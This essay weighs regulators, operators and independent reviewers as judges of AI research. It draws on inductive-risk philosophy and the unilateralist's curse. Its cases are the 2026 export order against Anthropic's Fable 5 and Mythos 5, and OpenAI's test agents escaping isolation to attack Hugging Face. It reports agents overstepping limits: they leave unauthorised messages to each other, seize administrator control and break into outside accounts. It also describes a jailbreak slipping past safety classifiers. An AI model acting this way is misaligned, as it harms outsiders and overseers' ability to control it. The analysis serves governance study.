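# Who should judge whether an AI research programme is irresponsible: regulators, operators or independent technical reviewers

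## What it means to judge an AI research programme irresponsible

An AI research programme is a sustained line of work on AI systems. It includes training models, testing them and using them inside the organisation, whether or not a product reaches the public. Some of this work can harm people who have no part in it. For example, a model under test may break into another company's computers, or an employee may use an unreleased model to commit a crime. Someone then has to decide whether the work is irresponsible and whether it must change or stop.

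The judge could be the operator, meaning the company, university or laboratory that runs the research. It could be a regulator, a state body with legal power over the research or its products. It could also be a group of independent technical reviewers, experts who neither run the research nor hold state power over it. Biologists, particle physicists, nuclear engineers and space agencies all faced this choice before AI developers did, and they settled it in different ways. In AI, the arrangements for judging research are recent, and most of them concern frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

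### Four questions in one verdict

The word "irresponsible" runs together four questions:

- How likely is harm, and how bad would it be? Answering this is risk assessment.
- How much risk is acceptable? Risk acceptance is the decision that an estimated risk is worth taking.
- Did the people in charge take due care?
- What should anyone do about it?

Reviewers can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose a laboratory wants to spend a year testing a model with its safeguards, the measures that prevent harmful use or behaviour, switched off. Two reviewers both estimate a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $2 billion, and both value the public benefit of the tests at $50 million. Reviewer A approves because the expected loss, 1% of $2 billion, is $20 million, which is less than the benefit. Reviewer B refuses, on the principle that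 nobody may impose more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion-dollar accident on people who have not agreed to it. Better evidence would bring them to the same verdict only if it raised the estimated chance above 2.5%, where Reviewer A would also refuse, or lowered it below 0.1%, where Reviewer B would also approve.

Due care is a separate matter from the size of the risk, because even a careful operator can run a programme that is too dangerous for anyone to run. The law professor Gabriel Weil described such a case in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Weil thought OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" but still inadequate. To prove fault, he pointed out, a plaintiff would first have to establish what reasonable care is, in a field where developers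 cannot verify whether a model has the goals they intended, and where the developer holds the evidence. Weil would rather make developers pay for such harm however careful they were, as the law already does with blasting and keeping wild animals.

Other lawyers still focus on whether the developer took enough care. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington said that a criminal case would require at least recklessness, while a civil negligence case could depend on whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. Calo expected foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such attacks have begun to happen. On that view, each incident raises the standard of care, and a developer may be negligent for relying on precautions that were adequate a year earlier.

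### Why the estimate and the decision are hard to separate

Philosophers of science have found it hard to separate assessing a risk from deciding whether to accept it. A leader in The Economist, which Mint republished in the summer of 2026, recommended roughly that experts do the first and politicians the second. It argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to tolerate and then stand back, since evaluating a model is a technical problem.

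The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

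Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements by only reporting a probability and letting others act on it. A scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, and so has again decided that the evidence suffices. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed with critics who faulted this argument, but argued that scientists who advise policy makers still cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

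Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which toxicologists dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat liver three times, in 1978 for the original study at Dow Chemical, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree and resorted to majority voting. Calling every borderline slide harmless raises few false alarms but misses some cancers, which makes regulation too lax, while calling them all malignant makes regulation too strict and its costs too high. Regulation also depended on how countries interpreted low doses. Those that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than those, such as the United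 States, that assumed none.

For Douglas, wanting a result to be true is still no reason to believe it, and values come in only when scientists weigh which error they would rather risk. She objects to leaving that weighing to politicians because they never see most of the choices. By the time a report reaches a minister, the pathologists' judgments on borderline slides have been reduced to a number. An AI evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or examines a developer's safety practices, is in the same position as the pathologists when its staff read in a log that a model switched off a monitoring tool and they must record this as either sabotage or a blunder. The staff cannot refer every such call to an elected official, but they can report which way they leaned and why.

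Alvin Weinberg described another obstacle in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Scientists can state some factual questions precisely but have no feasible experiment to answer them. He called these questions trans-scientific. For example, directly testing whether 150 millirems of X-rays, about the yearly dose that standard-setters then accepted, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level. Engineers used component failure rates to estimate the odds of a catastrophic reactor accident at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this by experience would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with one accident expected in that time. No one could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail, so the safety argument could also be wrong.

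The chance that an AI model will sabotage its developer's work looks much like this at present. But a reply to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. A judge has a reason to wait if another year of research may bring the answer, but if science can never provide one, somebody must decide without it. Weinberg thought the decision to proceed was then political, because it rests on values. For disputed technical questions that science could not settle, he favoured formal hearings with cross-examination, partly because they force experts to admit where their knowledge ends.

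### The case for each judge, and against

Operators know the most about their own research because their staff see failed tests and odd behaviour before anyone else does, and they can halt a training run at once. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves what systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. However, the operator profits if the work goes ahead, while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Kwon and Casper describe the competitive advantage of automating scarce expertise, including AI research, as too valuable for companies to forgo. Under such pressure, even an honest team can read borderline results in the way that lets the work continue.

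Regulators can compel an operator to comply, and they answer, at least indirectly, to the people who bear the risk. If accepting risk is a political decision, regulators have a stronger claim to make it than any company or panel of experts. It is doubtful, though, that they know enough to make it well. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to large amounts of computing can do the research needed to hold the laboratories to account. Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argued that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Regulators may also act for political reasons. The leader in Mint accused American politicians of horse-trading with AI companies, and Transformer's *Government control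 of AI has begun* described officials who pressured the AI company Anthropic although they had no specific legal authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so.

Independent reviewers face less commercial pressure than operators and less political pressure than regulators, and some have technical skills that governments lack. But they depend on others for access and funding. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and developers, accepts no payment for evaluating new models, but it has received model access and computing credits from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Reviewers may be the best people to estimate a risk, but they have no authority to accept it on behalf of everyone else.

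### What a judge may do, and how several judges go wrong

The effect of judging a programme irresponsible depends largely on the judge's powers. An operator can ignore a judge who can only advise. A judge who can publish still leaves the decision with the operator but makes a bad decision harder to hide. Other judges may be able to delay work, veto a step before it begins, or stop work already under way. Even advice can matter. Weinberg thought the influence of the American advisory committee on reactor safety at least partly explained why American reactors had containment shells when Soviet pressurised-water reactors did not. A mistaken opinion also does less harm than a mistaken veto, so it can make sense to trust the same experts to advise but not to veto.

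*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why good judgement may not be enough to prevent harm when several parties can act separately. Suppose that five well-meaning laboratories could each run the same experiment, which would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For *N* laboratories that each err with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which gives 65% for ten laboratories at the same 10% error rate. The outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, however sensible the average opinion. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

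The same arithmetic applies when any one reviewer can veto a project. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a sound project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues liken this to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The table below compares three rules for a group of five people who each err 10% of the time in either direction.

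| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a sound project does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can go ahead alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one member can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting looks best here, and it also did well in simulations by Bostrom and colleagues. For a catastrophic harm, though, someone might reasonably give up 41% of sound projects to get the protection in the bottom row. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much risk to accept. The figures also hold only if errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and if they always erred together, every figure in the table would be 10%.

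Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone share their evidence, set themselves a higher bar before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. If they defer to national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, and the most permissive one determines the outcome. A vote raises the problem of who takes part. If two of three capable parties favour a project that millions of affected people oppose, polling only those three seems a poor way to decide, and so does polling only AI laboratories.

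Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. Their argument for conformity is strongest where the action is irreversible, so it is a better reason to restrain a laboratory with a dangerous experiment than to silence a researcher who warns about one.

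### Judging research and judging a release

AI research can cause harm during training, testing or internal use, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, before a product launch gives a judge an obvious moment to step in. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had warned in January 2025 that a test just before release does nothing about a model that misbehaves in training or while staff are using it. It compared AI development to research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strong security long before anyone uses the results.

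The period before release can be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. It also reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During such periods, staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request. Internal models may also have access to the company's code and training systems. Delaney and colleagues worry about sabotage of AI research and misuse by employees. They also worry about theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because the developer's safeguards would then no longer protect anyone.

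Outsiders would notice little of this. Once a model is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper note. In the United States, nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before they test. An internal AI system may also change from week to week, leaving reviewers no final version to approve. A veto over release therefore does little to prevent dangers during research. The judge needs regular access to the work, and either the power to stop it or a rule that the operator must seek approval again at each major step.

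Earlier intervention also has a drawback, because developers often learn what a model can do through risky tests. Weil doubted that OpenAI had acted unreasonably in relaxing its models' safeguards, given what it knew at the time and the value of testing a less constrained model. A judge who forbids such a test prevents any accident it might cause, but may also keep people from discovering a danger that the model will still pose when someone else builds it.

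## The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overruled an operator, Anthropic, which had judged its new model safe to sell. The department used export controls, which in the AI industry it had mostly applied to computer chips, and its order took two of the company's models offline worldwide. Officials decided within days of the launch, relying on an unpublished technical report.

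### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after an executive order had created a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on new releases. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rated Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

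Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had reasons to want the launch to go well, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, nevertheless raised the matter with the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cited the Wall Street Journal, Jassy met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block access, and President Trump approved soon afterwards.

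At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), but did not order a general shutdown.

Because the order covered foreign persons, it also applied inside the United States. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian on a work visa in California would therefore have needed a licence to use Fable 5, even if they were an engineer at Anthropic. American citizens and permanent residents could have kept using it without one.

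Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night and left its older models running.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model, since they knew who the approved organisations were but could not know Fable 5's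 customers. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly set out the government's side. By his account, as Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials also feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

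Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It argued that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could prevent every jailbreak, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all releases of frontier models would stop.

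Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker with the same targets would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5.

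They show less about harder targets. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to show what Fable 5 might do for an attacker who used the same jailbreak on well-defended software. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5. That may well be right, but its published comparison cannot establish it. To find out, testers would have to check whether a jailbroken Fable 5 can solve problems that otherwise only Mythos 5 can solve.

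Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic had judged that model too risky to offer to the general public with Mythos 5's lighter ones. A jailbreak that fully succeeded on Fable 5 would therefore give any paying customer the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The same kind of failure in Haiku 4.5 would matter far less, because Haiku 4.5 is much less capable. Officials thus had a reason to be more alarmed by a jailbreak of Fable 5 than by the same jailbreak of an older model, even if the first demonstration looked trivial.

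Anthropic answered that its safeguards included a safety margin. It screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of hacking, and had deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It said the Amazon technique got past the classifiers but only into this margin. Suppose a classifier is set to block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and a user gets through a request with a 2% chance. The classifier has failed to do what it was set to do, but the user has probably obtained nothing dangerous. An outsider may therefore conclude that the safeguard is broken, while the developer thinks the margin worked as intended. Someone has to decide which requests belong in the margin, much as the pathologists in the dioxin studies had to classify borderline slides, and in June only Anthropic had made that decision.

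The accusation that Anthropic refused to act concerns due care rather than the size of the danger. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and did not mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This particular jailbreak could therefore be fixed, which supports Sacks's complaint if officials did ask for a fix and gave Anthropic enough time and information to make one. The new classifier also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests, so Anthropic had an honest reason to doubt that the fix was worthwhile.

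The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, seems to have shared Anthropic's high opinion of the safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff were impressed by safeguards that their secretary had treated as inadequate. But this account comes from the company under review, which did not say when the tests took place, and CAISI may have formed its view only after the order.

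### What the experts knew

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Kahn (2026), in Fortune, counted about 100 signatories the next day, including some academics and staff of Nvidia, Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June.

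The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security staff already used rival models for the same work. They thought the jailbreak had unlocked only the ability to check code for security problems. They did not consider this an offensive ability, and said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do it too. They also disputed that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, saying that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. They added that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that people in the field had joked about them on launch day.

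Nearly all of them wrote without having read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had read it because Anthropic privately sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work for them, which should never have led to an export control. She thought nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at protecting software.

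Moussouris was well qualified to judge. She sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, had served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board and had helped to create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws. She also already had a view about export controls, having spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, after its 2013 controls on "intrusion software" accidentally covered routine defensive work. That experience gave her good reason to expect the same mistake again, and perhaps made her quicker to find it.

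Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that administration officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's choice of her may have helped to bring on the order. Officials also held it against her that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of the government's cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election, had vouched for her analysis. These objections have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly, but they show that a reviewer chosen by one side may fail to persuade the other, however good the review.

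Her technical verdict was fairly accurate, with one exception. She predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but Anthropic blocked the reported technique within about two weeks. She was right that the fix would hinder defenders, because the new classifier blocks more of their legitimate requests. An official who fears a foreign intelligence service may gladly accept that trade-off, even if a defender may not.

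The long list of signatories adds less evidence than it seems to. The signatories knew from daily use what other models could do, which was the most important claim in their case, and Stamos had also spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. But the public evidence about what Amazon had found came from Anthropic's own tests and from one expert who had received the report from Anthropic. Another 150 people who had not read the report could not correct a mistake in either source.

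Moussouris, by contrast, argued that the models were so fundamental to security work that professionals would stake their reputations on the belief that the paper, whatever it contained, did not justify taking them away. That meant deciding how much risk to accept before seeing the estimate of the risk. The signatories knew better than most officials what defenders would lose, but they were entitled to accept the risk only for themselves, not for the hospital or water company that an attacker might hit. They were also among those who would benefit most from Fable 5's return.

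The signatories also left the fear of foreign use largely unanswered. Axios reported that officials were concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, and a foreign intelligence service might want Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to the Amazon jailbreak. The signatories replied that Chinese developers were advancing quickly and that the order deprived American defenders of a tool while attackers kept theirs. But outsiders lack some of the intelligence needed to judge whether that outweighs the danger of selling the model abroad.

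Even so, the government had the harder case to make, because it had taken the action. It published no test in which Fable 5 did something that other models could not. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar abilities to find and patch flaws. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. If the ability itself was too dangerous for foreigners to have, the government should have restricted every model sold with it. If Fable 5 was different, officials could have asked CAISI or another technical team to show how.

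### What review was available

The Commerce Department made its decision with few checks inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that agencies had not reviewed the decision together and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. BIS could act quickly because its rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

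The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* lets a company appeal a BIS action within the department to the Under Secretary, the post Kessler holds. The Under Secretary may refuse a hearing, and the Under Secretary's decision is final. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If Anthropic had appealed, Kessler or a delegate would have had to decide whether Lutnick, Kessler's superior, had been wrong.

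Courts also have little power to review export-control decisions. With two exceptions, 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts these decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult before they make rules and lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or misread the law. Judges can still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but such a claim is very hard to win.

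The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to challenge an export-control decision in court. Commerce had put a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region on its export blacklist over forced labour. The mill's owners argued that Congress had created the list to deal with threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The court refused to treat this as an ordinary question of what the statute means, and required the owners to show, among other things, that the agency had plainly broken a specific limit that was "clear and mandatory". It quoted an earlier ruling that compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. The judges also gave the government further deference because the case touched on foreign policy and national security.

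This standard matters because the legal basis of the Fable order was open to serious doubt. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied partly on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is a considerable stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" the technology, because users receive Fable 5's answers but never its weights or source code.

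Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights, by asking a model enough questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this argument would probably not work in law. BIS had previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and its rules do not count giving a foreign national a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

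These arguments might well have succeeded against Commerce in an ordinary court review, but they would probably have failed under *Changji*. Several rest on the department's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit questioned whether breaking a regulation can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. Critics also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access, as a sign that it did not yet have that power. The mill's owners had made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court held that an unenacted bill creates no clear legal command. A challenger to the Fable order would have needed to find a plain prohibition in the statute itself.

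No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that it dropped the case after access returned. Individual members of Congress could question the order but not overturn it. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Office of Rep. Liccardo told Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for the rest of the AI industry.

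Anthropic has had a fuller hearing in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude models from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different legal provisions, and the courts disagreed.

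In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written *Changji*, held for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national-security tasks. The company's good intentions did not matter, he held, because the law concerned its conduct. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing restrictions on a product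 is not the kind of risk that the law covers.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it on 13 October (Krumins 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) argued that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

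In these two cases, judges examined the government's evidence and motives and published reasons that others could criticise. Nobody outside the government could do this with the Fable order. The judges still deferred heavily to the Pentagon in one case, and they took about six months or more to rule. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so even a court with full powers of review might have ruled too late to help Anthropic, unless it had granted an emergency injunction. It could have settled whether Commerce may do the same thing again, but that question went unanswered when Legion's lawsuit ended.

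### The terms of the reversal and the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what these were. On 30 June Anthropic said that when a new model materially advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security, it will give selected government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this work, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded because of the order.

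The reasons for both the order and its reversal remain obscure. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes an announcement in which Lutnick referred to a BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion to foreign users that the models "now" presented, but the department did not publish that evaluation. Bloomberg published the letter of 12 June, but the Amazon report stayed private, and Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the concerns in it. An outside expert therefore cannot check whether the new classifier removed a real danger or whether the government had overreacted and needed a way to back down.

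The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic admitted that governments had no common standard for when to act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
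- how easily someone could learn of it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were sound. It might score high on the last, because the press had described the technique within days. A shared scale would at least have let Anthropic and the government say where they disagreed, but it would not have settled what score justifies a recall. The companies drafting the scale also have a commercial interest in where that threshold is set.

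The government controlled the release of OpenAI's next model, which the German broadcaster DW identified as GPT-5.6, less formally. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do. At the government's request, it was releasing them to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a short-term step and the best path to wider availability in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. Axios reported that OpenAI had also complained that the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

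The government had just shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company that did not cooperate, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to its request. Because officials issued no order, OpenAI had no licence requirement to appeal, and customers who wanted GPT-5.6 had no government decision to challenge in court. Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos 5. On the day Lutnick withdrew the last controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners in the US and abroad would get the model.

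## OpenAI's inquiry into its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the dismissal of three researchers

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability when they escaped from an isolated test environment. Most of them ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI did not plan the attack and took about a week to discover it. The government had kept its evidence private in the Fable 5 dispute, but here the operator, OpenAI, held the evidence. OpenAI decided who could examine it, which questions they could answer and what they could publish.

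### Who could have stopped the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Its agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on an internal system on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run and advised against it. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the system. The company rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

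The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that agents also got into other outside accounts, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

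The advice of 27 June on whether a piece of research was too dangerous to continue came from whoever was on call that day. OpenAI has more senior bodies for such judgements, which work under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical".

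The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a non-binding recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he appoints, then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, sits above management and can demand information and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

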